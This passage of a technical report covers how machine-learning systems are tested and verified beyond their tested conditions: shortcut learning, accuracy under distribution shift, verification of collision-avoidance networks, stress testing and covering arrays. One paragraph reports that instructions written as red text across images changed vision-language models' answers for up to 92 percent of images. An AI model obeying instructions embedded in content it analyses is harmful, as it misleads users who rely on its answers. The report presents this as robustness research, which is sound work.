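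The design of the networks is part of the cause. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere in an image, so an object's position should not matter. To save computation, however, most such networks discard some positions between layers, for example every second one. If a detector responds only when a wheel is exactly at its centre, and the network keeps only even-numbered positions, the response is lost whenever the wheel is centred on an odd-numbered pixel. In one of the tested networks, these steps together keep one position in 60 in each direction, so only one shift in 3,600 is sure to leave the answer unchanged.

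Azulay and Weiss also built a network that discards no positions and trained it on small images. Its answers never changed when the images were shifted, and it was about 80 percent accurate, the same as an otherwise similar network. The design makes the constant L in the smoothness bound zero for shifts, so testers don't have to estimate it. However, the method requires too much computation to be practical for large images, and it doesn't guarantee stable answers when rotation, lighting or background changes.

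Developers already train networks on many crops of the same photograph, which could in principle make up for the design. Azulay and Weiss found that this works only for pictures resembling the training set, and training pictures can be very alike. Almost every ImageNet photograph of a Tibetan terrier is a centred close-up of the dog's face. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of test images very similar to the training images, but it changed the label of the least similar ones nearly 30 percent of the time, even with ordinary cropping. Test images drawn from the same collection mostly resemble the training images, so they make a network look more stable than it will be on less familiar images.

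### Why training favours shortcuts

Training adjusts a network's parameters to make its average error on the training examples as small as possible:

minimise (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of training images, f(xᵢ) is the network's answer to image xᵢ, yᵢ is the correct label, and the loss is a penalty for a wrong or uncertain answer. The loss depends only on the answer and the label, not on the reason behind the answer, so the network can lower the total by using any feature that predicts the label in these images, whether or not that feature belongs to the object.

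*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) gives the example of sea in the background of ship photographs. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 pictures of ships, 950 of them at sea, and 1,000 pictures of trucks, 50 of them beside the sea. A rule that labels every picture with sea as a ship and every other picture as a truck is right for 1,900 of the 2,000 pictures, or 95 percent. A rule based on the shape of the hull might reach only 92 percent, because some ships are small or partly hidden. If training could produce only one of these rules, it would produce the sea rule, because that rule is more accurate on these pictures.

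The sea rule would also score higher, at 95 percent, on a test using further pictures from the same collection. But it fails for every ship in dry dock, where the hull rule would still be right about 92 percent of the time. A real network usually combines many such cues, so its accuracy drops less sharply. Researchers call cues like the sea, and the tyre tracks that the imaginary vehicle recogniser looked for, shortcuts or *spurious correlations*.

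A change of viewpoint can remove a useful cue in the same way. A row of windows identifies a bus from the side but is not visible from directly overhead. Even a cue that is part of the object can therefore fail when the angle changes.

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image textures, backgrounds and clinical habits in medical data among known shortcuts, and warns that average accuracy can be high while accuracy for particular groups is unacceptably low. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers retrained two vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on examples where familiar shortcuts give the wrong answer. As the share of these examples rose, both models became more accurate on images of that kind and less accurate on ordinary ones. This suggests shortcuts had contributed to their original scores.

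### An Air Force targeting trial

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the second task.

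The 90 percent figure was the program's confidence in its answers, not a measured success rate, although people often describe the trial as a fall in accuracy from 90 to 25 percent. Defense One reports that the program did well under its original conditions but gives no score. The trial is therefore better evidence of misplaced confidence than of how far accuracy fell.

We also can't tell from this case how much the viewing angle mattered, because the sensor and the number of missiles changed at the same time. The account comes from Simpson's remarks, not a published study, and it gives no sample size or description of the program. Simpson attributed the failure to training on the wrong data, which fits the shortcut explanation but does not test it. If his account is right, a runtime monitor that relied on the program's stated confidence would have missed most of its errors.

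Maven, a Pentagon system that finds objects in surveillance images, also reportedly does worse in adverse conditions such as bad weather. Military Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, puts its accuracy at about 60 percent overall and below 30 percent in those conditions. Human analysts scored 84 percent overall. A commander who knew only Maven's overall figure would expect about twice the accuracy it delivers in bad weather.

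### Predicting average accuracy on new images

Despite these failures, a model's average accuracy on new data can often be predicted from its test score. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many designs. They scored each model on held-out images from its own training collection and on images from a different source, then plotted one score against the other. Accuracy was usually lower on the images from the different source, but for many pairs of sources the points lay close to a straight line.

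The line appears most clearly after a probit transformation, written Φ⁻¹. This replaces a percentage with a position on the normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 97.7 percent becomes about 2. The relation is then:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

If a is 1 and b is −0.5, a model with 90 percent accuracy on the old data would score about 78 percent on the new data, and a model with 99 percent would score about 97 percent. The better model loses fewer points, but both lie on the same line.

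The line relating old scores to new ones can fit very closely. One measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for, which is 1 for a perfect fit. Miller and colleagues found an R² of 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models tested on a second collection of photographs assembled by the same method, 0.984 for 162 classifiers of satellite images tested on pictures from later years, and 0.975 for 39 models that estimate the pose of computer-drawn objects, tested under changed lighting and textures. So a model's average on new data can be highly predictable from its old average, even when it is much lower.

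One reason accuracy falls on images from a new source is that a larger share of them are often difficult. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* identifies such shifts as a major source of lost accuracy. Suppose one model recognises 98 percent of easy images and 60 percent of hard ones, while a better model recognises 99 and 70 percent. If hard images make up 10 percent of the test, the models score about 94 and 96 percent. If hard images make up 40 percent of a new source, the scores fall to about 83 and 87 percent, with the better model still ahead.

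Changes in a network's answers on single images can also cancel out in the average. Azulay and Weiss placed their shrunken photographs at random, so moving them all by one pixel produced nearly the same mix of positions as before. Average accuracy should therefore hardly change, because about as many answers become right as become wrong. But the label can still change for a fifth of the photographs, so a tester could predict the average well without knowing how the network would label a given photograph after the shift.

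The straight line is of limited use for untested conditions because its slope and height differ from one new source of images to another. To draw it, testers need labelled images from the new source and the scores of several models on them. For example, they can predict how a new traffic-sign reader will do in snow from its score on ordinary roads, but only if they have already tested other readers in snow.

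### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also report clear exceptions, including Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which models look for breast cancer. Models with 95 percent accuracy at the hospitals that supplied the training data scored anywhere from about 50 percent, no better than chance, to 95 percent at a new hospital. A buyer could not have used the original scores to pick the models that worked there. Much of the difference between the hospitals is in how they stain and scan tissue.

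In another exception, the researchers added random noise to small photographs. When the noise was equally strong at every pixel and independent between pixels, R² was only 0.44. When they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93.

They offer a simplified theory of when the line should hold. Each of two classes is a cloud of points in d dimensions, and the change of source shrinks the distance between the clouds by a factor α, multiplies their spread σ by γ, and pushes them in a random direction by an amount β. With probability at least 1 − δ, a linear classifier then satisfies:

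|Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) − (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)| ≤ (β/(γσ)) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

The right-hand side shrinks as d grows, and with 100 times as many dimensions it is a tenth as large, because a shift in a random direction rarely aligns with the few directions that matter to a classifier. The result requires the shift to be independent of the classifier, so the linear trend can disappear if an adversary who knows the classifier chooses the direction. A military buyer should therefore be careful about relying on the trend, since an enemy chooses some of the conditions.

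A strong correlation between models' scores on old and new data can also hide groups of images for which it fails. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,800 models that judge whether a chest X-ray shows an abnormality. Across all 71,433 images from a new hospital system, models that scored higher on the old data also tended to score higher on the new data, with a correlation of 0.86. Using an optimisation method, the researchers then found 55,000 images, about 77 percent of the set, on which the relation reversed, with a correlation of −0.60. Models that improved overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest region or conditions of the lining around the lungs.

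A search for negative correlations tends to find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images using one group of models and measured the correlation on other models. Random subsets of images still showed the usual positive correlation. The size of the reversed group varied greatly and was only about 6 percent in a set of drawings and other artistic images, so large reversed groups may not be typical.

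Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with features irrelevant to the task can be enough to make models that score better on the old data do worse on new data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods that estimate accuracy on new images without labels. It finds that these methods fail on data sets where strong spurious correlations define the groups, but rank models reasonably well where the groups are defined by object type and lack such correlations.

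### Does every new image require extrapolation?

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) makes a more general claim that is easy to confuse with the argument about untested conditions. The paper treats each image as a point, with one coordinate for each number used to represent the image. A new image counts as interpolation only if it lies inside the *convex hull* of the training images, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them.

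With many dimensions, a new point almost always falls outside. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. In 100 dimensions, about 63 percent of it is within the outermost 1 percent of the radius (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and in 1,000 dimensions almost all of it is. A new random point is therefore likely to be further out in some direction than every earlier point. For points spread evenly through a ball, the number of training points N needed to keep new ones inside the hull is roughly:

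N > 2^(d/2) / d

For 100 dimensions, this gives an N of about 11 trillion. The ImageNet pictures in the study have 150,528 dimensions, for which N would have more than 22,000 digits.

New images can still fall outside the convex hull of the training images after a trained network has turned them into a simpler form. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with a network trained on ImageNet that describes each image by 512 numbers. When they used 10 of those numbers, 90 percent of the ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images, but when they used 30, only 1 percent did.

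Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) disputes this part of the argument in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. Bonnasse-Gahot found that most test images lay inside the hull after a second network compressed the activity in the last hidden layer into fewer dimensions. Whether an image counts as interpolation therefore depends on the space used to measure it. Both papers agree that lying inside the hull is a poor guide to whether a network will get an image right.

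Ordinary ImageNet test pictures lie outside the convex hull of the training pictures, but this does not show that test results fail to carry over. Classifiers still recognise most of these pictures, and a random sample still gives a sound estimate of average performance. Lying inside the hull does not guarantee that a picture is recognisable either, since the average of a ship photograph and a truck photograph from the training set is inside the hull but looks like a double exposure.

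Testers also usually interpolate between conditions, such as viewing angles, rather than between pixel values. The convex-hull result does not show how fast performance changes from one angle to the next.

### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

Current models interpret viewpoints much better than models from two years earlier. In a test from *VISTA* (2026), models saw six views of a household appliance, or a larger set of views of one of its parts, and had to say which way was the front. GPT-5.4 was right in 63 of 68 cases, compared with 38 for GPT-4o. Both were good at finding the top, with 65 and 62 correct. The sample is small, with only 10 appliances, but a gain of 25 cases is too large to attribute to chance. The models saw each object from several standard directions at once, so the test does not measure how well they would do with a single unusual view.

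*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and Perin, 2024) tested single odd views more directly. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4 were unreliable on objects in unusual poses, whereas Gemini 1.5 did very well. People also did well, but their performance fell to the level of the weaker networks when they saw the images only briefly. The weakness Alcorn and colleagues found in 2018 was no longer universal by 2024.

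Even very small changes to an image can change a model's answer. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) tested eight sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels on each image, asking the same question each time. A single shift changed GPT-4o's answer in 8 percent of cases and Gemini 2.0 Flash's in 7 percent. At least one of the eight shifts changed GPT-4o's answer for 19 percent of the images and Gemini's for 17 percent.

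The changed answers were concentrated in a minority of images. At least one of the eight shifts changed the answer for 19 percent of images, whereas about 49 percent would have been affected if each shift had independently had an 8 percent chance of changing the answer for every image (1 − 0.92⁸). Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that answers that stayed the same under small image changes were much more likely to be correct. Testers can therefore use small changes to find doubtful answers without knowing the right ones, although a model that relies on a shortcut may give the same wrong answer every time.

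Changing the setting had a far larger effect. The researchers wrote red text across the pictures, such as an instruction to answer "No". At least one of these texts changed GPT-4o's answer for 92 percent of images and Gemini's for 41 percent. Street cameras also record signs and posters with words on them, so a test set without any text would not reveal this weakness.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are no longer leading models. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that for about 38 percent of images, at least one harmless change altered the answer of Qwen3-VL-2B, a newer but very small model. Rosenfeld and colleagues had found 34 percent on the same benchmark for an older, larger model from the same family, using a different set of changes. These results do not show how stable the largest current models are.

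A model with a good average score can fail at particular viewpoints. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compares vision encoders, the components that turn images into numbers for other programs to use. DINOv3 was generally the best, but at extreme viewpoints it was among the worst for coat racks and guitar stands. In *PROGRESSLM* (2026), models were given a demonstration of a task and had to judge from an image how far the task had progressed. Most did substantially worse when the camera's position differed from the one in the demonstration. Prompting them to reason step by step barely helped the weaker models and only modestly helped strong ones such as GPT-5.

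A robot can fail at a task when its camera is in a different position. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) moved a simulated camera around a robot in steps of 5 degrees, from 90 degrees on one side to 90 degrees on the other. With unfamiliar camera positions, a standard control model slid a block correctly in 18.3 percent of attempts and switched off a lamp in 29.8 percent. A method designed to cope with camera changes raised these rates to 44.5 and 58.0 percent.

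Varied training views seem to help more. *G3VLA* (2026) trained the same type of control model on simulated demonstrations from 16 camera positions. The model succeeded in 86.1 percent of attempts from those positions and 80.6 percent from eight new ones. Adding training in 3D geometry raised the rates to 89.1 and 87.0 percent, which cut the gap from 5.5 points to 2.1. The two studies used different tasks, so their success rates are not directly comparable. The rates for new positions are also averages over eight views the researchers chose, so a robot could still fail from other positions.

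## Aircraft collision avoidance: a domain small enough to check

An image classifier can take in more than 100,000 numbers for each picture, too many for anyone to check every combination. Researchers have trained much smaller networks, with only five continuous inputs each, to keep drones clear of other aircraft. For some ranges of those inputs, other researchers have proved what the networks do at every point, so they do not need to interpolate between tested ones.

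### From a table to 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Its successor, ACAS X, has a version for unmanned aircraft called ACAS Xu, which advises turns instead. Its designers calculated the best advisory for each situation in a large grid and stored the results in a table, so the aircraft only has to look up the advisory for its current situation.

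*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that this table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft computers. As an experimental replacement, researchers trained neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes. The advice depends on seven quantities. Two of them, the previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine), determine which of 45 networks is used. The other five are the network's inputs, which are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible advisories, which are a weak or strong turn to the left or right and "clear of conflict", meaning that no turn is necessary. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen.

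A tester could in principle check the table entry by entry. The networks also produce outputs for all situations between the entries, and any of these could be wrong. Katz and colleagues note that earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but consider this insufficient to rule out faults in the networks.

A rough calculation supports them. Suppose each encounter supplied 50 different situations, or 75 million in all, spread evenly over the domain of a single network. Each of the five inputs would then have about 38 levels, because 38⁵ is about 79 million. The system works at distances of up to 60,760 feet, so neighbouring levels would be about 1,600 feet apart in distance and 9.5 degrees apart in angle. Aviation engineers count two aircraft within 500 feet of each other horizontally, at about the same altitude, as a near mid-air collision. A grid with steps of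 100 feet, 1 degree and 10 feet per second would need about a trillion points for each network and would still have gaps.

### How Reluplex checks every input in a region

The networks consist of simple units. Each unit adds up the outputs of the previous layer, multiplied by fixed weights, and then applies a function called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

If the sum z is positive, the unit is active and outputs z unchanged; if z is negative, the unit is inactive and outputs zero. For any fixed set of active units, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, so the network is piecewise linear, like a surface made of flat facets.

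To prove a property, the solver searches for a counterexample, an input in the chosen region that produces a forbidden output. When the state of every unit is fixed, this search means solving a set of linear equations and inequalities. The simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, either finds a solution or shows that none exists.

A network with one input x and two units is enough to show the procedure:

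h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose a tester wants to prove that the output y stays below 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1. The solver looks for an x in that range with y of at least 1.5. If only the first unit is active, then y = x, so x would have to be at least 1.5, which is out of range. If only the second is active, then y = −x, so x would have to be −1.5 or less, which is also out of range. If both are active or both inactive, then x = 0 and y = 0. No case contains a counterexample, so the property holds for every x in the range, including values nobody has tested. If the tester had instead claimed that y stays below 0.5, the solver would have found a counterexample such as x = 0.7.

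Each collision-avoidance network has 300 units, each either active or inactive, so checking every combination separately would mean up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of them. It first treats the sum entering each unit and the value leaving it as separate quantities, which may temporarily break the ReLU rule. It solves the linear part, then repairs the units that break the rule one at a time. It splits the problem into an active case and an inactive case for a unit only after trying to repair that unit five times.

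A split also narrows the values that other units can take. If the sum entering a unit can now lie only between 2 and 7, that unit must be active, and the solver doesn't have to split on it. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 percent of the units settled all the others. When a case leads to a contradiction, the solver discards that case and every case beneath it. If all the cases end in contradictions, the solver has proved the property. Otherwise it returns a specific input, which the tester can run through the network to confirm the failure.

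### What the solver proved, and how long it took

One property is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and coming towards the drone. The formal version specifies a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, a direction within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, a nearly opposite heading, and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the drone and 960 for the intruder. Katz and colleagues proved the property for all 42 networks to which it applied. The proofs took 7.8 hours in total, or about 11 minutes per network.

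Other properties took much longer. The table gives six of the ten that they tested.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder close ahead, moving away but slower than the drone: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
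| Intruder sufficiently far away: always "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: only "clear of conflict" or another weak left | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |

Simulations had already shown the disagreement between the network and the original table that the counterexample confirmed, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The property in the last row covers that network's entire input range, which helps explain why the solver ran out of time. Most of the successful proofs cover smaller regions.

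The solver can also guarantee smoothness, which test results alone cannot. Katz and colleagues took five arbitrary inputs to one network, each made up of five numbers, and checked whether a small change to any or all of those numbers could alter the advisory. For three of the inputs, they proved that no change of up to 0.1 in each number alters it. For the other two, they found a change of 0.05 or less that alters the advisory, but proved that no change of up to 0.025 does. Within those limits, a single test result holds for every neighbouring input. The slowest proof took four hours for one input.

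These results are strong, but rounding errors could make them wrong. Reluplex uses rounded numbers, as most software does, because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors and corrected them when they grew too large, but acknowledge that this does not strictly guarantee a correct answer.

### A safe network and a safe flight

A proof about one answer from a network is weak evidence of where the aircraft will be 30 seconds later. In the property about an approaching intruder, the aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so at the same altitude they would meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves the drone sideways by only about 20 feet. The network gives the right kind of answer throughout the region, but too late to prevent the collision.

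To show that the drone avoids collisions, researchers must analyse the *closed loop*, in which the network outputs a turn advisory, the aircraft moves, and the new positions become the network's next inputs. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this for the same design of 45 networks. They made the system's task easier by assuming perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

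Their method rounds positions, headings and speeds to a grid before they reach the network. The network can then receive only a finite number of inputs, so a computer can run it on each one that matters. Values between grid points never reach the network, so they don't need to be tested. The method works for networks of any size or type, but only if they have few input variables.

Bak and Tran start from every possible near collision and work backwards. They divide the near collisions into small blocks and calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each advisory. They keep only the earlier positions from which the network would have given that advisory, then go back another second. If no earlier positions remain, that block is unreachable. If the search reaches a position where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it has found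 a path from a safe start to a near collision.

When the search found a path to a collision, Bak and Tran made the grid finer to check whether the rounding had caused it. They eventually found cases where the original networks also steered the drone into a collision without any rounding. They could prove the rounded system safe only under stricter limits on the drone's own speed.

The assumptions are so favourable that a proof of safety would have provided little evidence about flights with noisy sensors and intruders that turn. The collisions are more informative, because a collision avoidance system should at least work under ideal conditions. However, the finding applies to an early prototype, not to the table that the networks were meant to replace.

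### Searching for the likeliest near collision

Testers of ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X meant to replace TCAS directly, received a compiled program from the FAA and could not see its internal state. They could run it in a simulator but could not apply a solver like Reluplex. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore searched for the most likely failures. A simulator can easily produce a near collision by having one pilot suddenly dive at another aircraft, but designers learn more from failures that could plausibly occur.

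At each simulated second, the pilots' intended manoeuvres vary at random, according to a model based on radar records of US air traffic. Write xₜ for the random events at second t and p(xₜ) for their probability given the situation at that moment. The search tries to maximise

p(x₀) × p(x₁) × p(x₂) × …

among the sequences that end in a near collision. It does so with reinforcement learning. The learning program chooses the random events and receives a large reward if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If they miss, it receives a penalty equal to the distance by which they missed, which guides it towards closer encounters. At every step it also receives the logarithm of the probability of the events it chose. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a higher total means a more likely sequence.

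Lee and colleagues' search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. The encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near collision, and the search then steered them towards one, so these figures are not accident rates. With the same computing time, ordinary random simulation of two-aircraft encounters found no near collisions.

Several near collisions happened because the simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to a first advisory. One aircraft was above the other when it received an instruction to climb, but had dropped below it by the time its pilot responded, so the climb brought the two closer together. With three aircraft, the search found a weakness in how the systems coordinate. They exchange messages in pairs to decide who climbs and who descends, and an aircraft that receives conflicting messages normally stays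 level while the other two move. In rare cases, all three received conflicting messages and none moved out of the way. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

The search also found encounters that ACAS X handled worse than the older TCAS. In 75 million random encounters, ACAS X had performed better on average, reducing the probability of a near collision from 4.4 to 3.6 in 10,000. Lee and colleagues then ran both systems on the same encounters and searched for cases in which only one of them failed. Among 27,000 flight paths from each search, they found 28 near collisions with ACAS X alone and 39 with TCAS alone. One reason for the 28 is that ACAS X alerts later, which reduces unnecessary alarms but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

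In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, the search found no near collision. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near collision was impossible from those starting positions or whether the search had missed one. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, likewise says that stress tests do not guarantee performance because they do not necessarily cover every scenario. Testers of driverless cars use related searches to find rare crashes.

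### How far verification tools have reached

Katz and colleagues also proved that checking such properties is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast in the worst case as the problem grows. Better tools can still solve many practical cases, and an annual competition has compared such tools since 2020. α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. It calculates the range of values that each unit can take, layer by layer, and splits the problem into cases when those ranges are too wide to determine whether the property holds.

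*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the networks that the tools had to check. Each collision-avoidance network had about 13,000 parameters, the traffic-sign networks had up to 1.7 million, and the largest image classifier had 138 million and took 150,528 inputs. That classifier was in the extended part of the competition, for problems that fewer than half of the teams had voted to include. The organisers of the problem set for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, had to make the networks smaller. Their two image classifiers had only two and three layers and correctly classified about 60 percent of a standard collection of small pictures.

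The regions are also small. For those two classifiers, the tools had to prove that the label stays the same when each colour value in one picture changes by at most 1/255, roughly the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. Turning a traffic sign by a few degrees changes many pixels by far more than that, so the proof does not cover untested viewing angles.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call the verification of neural networks an "open problem". They also had to tighten the rules on counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples slightly outside the specified limits, to allow for rounding, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require counterexamples to lie exactly within the input limits, but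 very close to a boundary the result can still depend on the software that runs the network.

### Stating what to prove

Someone also has to write the property as a formula, and the formula may be wrong. Katz and colleagues tested whether "clear of conflict" could be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. They found cases where it was in 35 of 36 networks, but judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. A new specification language in the 2026 competition can express properties that involve several networks, which a tester would need to compare a network with its retrained successor.

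Camera images are harder to check because nobody has a formula for "every picture of a car 20 metres ahead". One problem set that Kaulen and colleagues describe therefore uses a second network to generate such pictures from five numbers, including the distance to the car. The tools can then check every picture the network generates from small ranges of those numbers. But the proof covers only generated pictures, so testers still need evidence that real camera images resemble them closely enough.

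The tester must also say which inputs belong to the operating domain. Experts usually set a range for each quantity, but it is hard to specify how the quantities depend on one another. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the domain from recorded conditions instead. Each record i gives a new condition x a score αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1, which falls as x gets further away from it. The scores combine as follows:

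α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two nearby records score 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest score almost zero, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition counts as inside the domain if the total reaches a threshold, which the researchers set using records they had held back.

The method was tested on data from experimental vertical and horizontal collision-avoidance systems, with 622,110 and 385,925 records respectively. More than 99 percent of the conditions it accepted were inside the known domain. But with a threshold meant to exclude 10 percent of new recorded conditions, it accepted only 59 percent of the test conditions inside the vertical system's domain and 46 percent of those inside the horizontal system's, because the records left large parts of both domains uncovered.

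This caution is an advantage over a convex hull around the data. When the researchers removed the records from one region of the vertical system's domain, the hull still included 55 percent of the conditions there, while the new method's boundary included 4 percent. A tester could use such a boundary to choose regions for a solver to check, or to warn operators when a system enters conditions unlike those on record.

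Christensen and colleagues caution that the boundary marks where data are dense and does not guarantee that the system is safe inside it. A dangerous condition stays inside the domain if it occurs in the records. For example, the collisions that Bak and Tran found occurred within the ranges of speed and distance that developers had used to train the networks.

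## Covering combinations of conditions

The collision-avoidance networks take only five numbers each, so researchers could prove how they behave over whole regions of input. An autonomous vehicle meets far more varied conditions, and the Department of Defense estimates that these have billions or trillions of combinations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has developed a way to measure coverage in domains of this size. It counts combinations of only a few factors at a time. A test set has full *t-way coverage* if, for every choice of t factors, every combination of their values appears in at least one test. A *covering array* is a table of tests with this property, with one test per row.

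NIST's standard example has ten conditions, each either on or off, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 full combinations. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten conditions, and each trio has 2³ = 8 settings, so there are 960 three-way settings. Each test fixes all ten conditions, so it covers one setting for each of the 120 trios. Eight tests would be enough if no setting repeated. With ten conditions some repeats are unavoidable, but 13 tests can cover all 960 settings.

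In a smaller case, four on/off conditions have 24 two-way settings, because they form six pairs and each pair has four settings. Kuhn, in *Assured Autonomy*, shows that the tests 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111 contain 19 of them, which is 79 percent coverage. The five tests 0000, 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110 contain all 24. For example, their first two digits are 00, 01, 10, 11 and 11, which include all four settings of the first two conditions.

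Suppose the ten conditions include low sun, a wet road and a faded sign, and a sign reader always fails when all three occur together. At least one of the 13 tests must include all three, so the testers will see the failure. A designed experiment that models only pairs of factors could miss it. The 13 tests could also miss a failure that needs four conditions, because any four conditions have 16 combinations, more than 13 tests can cover.

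### How many factors a failure needs

The method is useful only if failures depend on few factors at once. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined whether this is true by analysing 329 error reports from a large NASA system for managing scientific data and comparing them with earlier studies of other software.

One of those studies covered 15 years of medical device recalls. Of 342 recalls involving software, 109 had enough detail to show how many conditions triggered the failure. Testing all pairs of settings would have exposed 97 percent of these 109 failures, and the most complex needed four conditions. One ventilator could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. In another study, of early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions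 triggered more than 70 percent of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. Kuhn and colleagues found no failure that needed more than six conditions in any of the software they reviewed.

According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, later work on thousands of failure reports found the same limit for all or nearly all failures. The limit probably exists partly because programmers usually write conditions that involve only a few variables.

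The records contain only failures that somebody noticed and described. A failure that needs nine conditions at once may not have happened yet, and the 233 recalls without enough detail may have included the more complicated failures. Kuhn and colleagues did find that failures in finished products were no harder to trigger than those in systems under development, which is some evidence against there being many undetected complicated faults. But they warn that the method may work less well for software that depends on the order of events, as driving software does.

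The number of tests grows quickly with the size of the combinations covered and with the number of values per factor. With 20 factors at 10 values each, any four factors have 10,000 possible settings, so four-way coverage takes at least 10,000 tests, and about 20,000 in practice. Six-way coverage takes at least a million, which is still a tiny fraction of the 10²⁰ full combinations. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls testing all four- to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", but says this cannot guarantee finding every defect.

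### From switches to pictures

All the evidence in the 2004 paper comes from hand-written software, so the limit of six is weak evidence about learned systems. Each output of a neural network typically depends on many inputs, and nothing guarantees that a wrong answer depends on only a few of them. A tester also can't interpret a combination of three pixel values. Most possible combinations of pixels look like noise, and no camera will ever produce them.

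Testers therefore use factors that describe the scene, such as weather, time of day and type of road. Kuhn counts these factors in reported road accidents. A white truck against a bright sky counts as two factors, as does a flooded road with a high speed limit, a combination that later figured in a recall by the driverless-taxi company Waymo. But a few chosen accidents cannot establish a general limit on the number of factors, and a description of the scene does not determine what the system will do. Two photographs of a white truck against a bright sky differ in thousands of pixels, and a classifier may get one right and the other wrong.

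One test per combination is too few when a system fails only some of the time, for the same reason testers need repeated trials at a single test point. A sign reader that misreads 30 percent of faded signs on wet roads in low sun would pass a single test of that combination 70 percent of the time.

Testers also have to divide continuous factors into ranges. Alcorn and colleagues found that turning an object by about 10 degrees was typically enough to make a classifier fail. If testers group viewing angles into 30-degree ranges, a pose the classifier gets right and a pose it gets wrong can count as the same condition.

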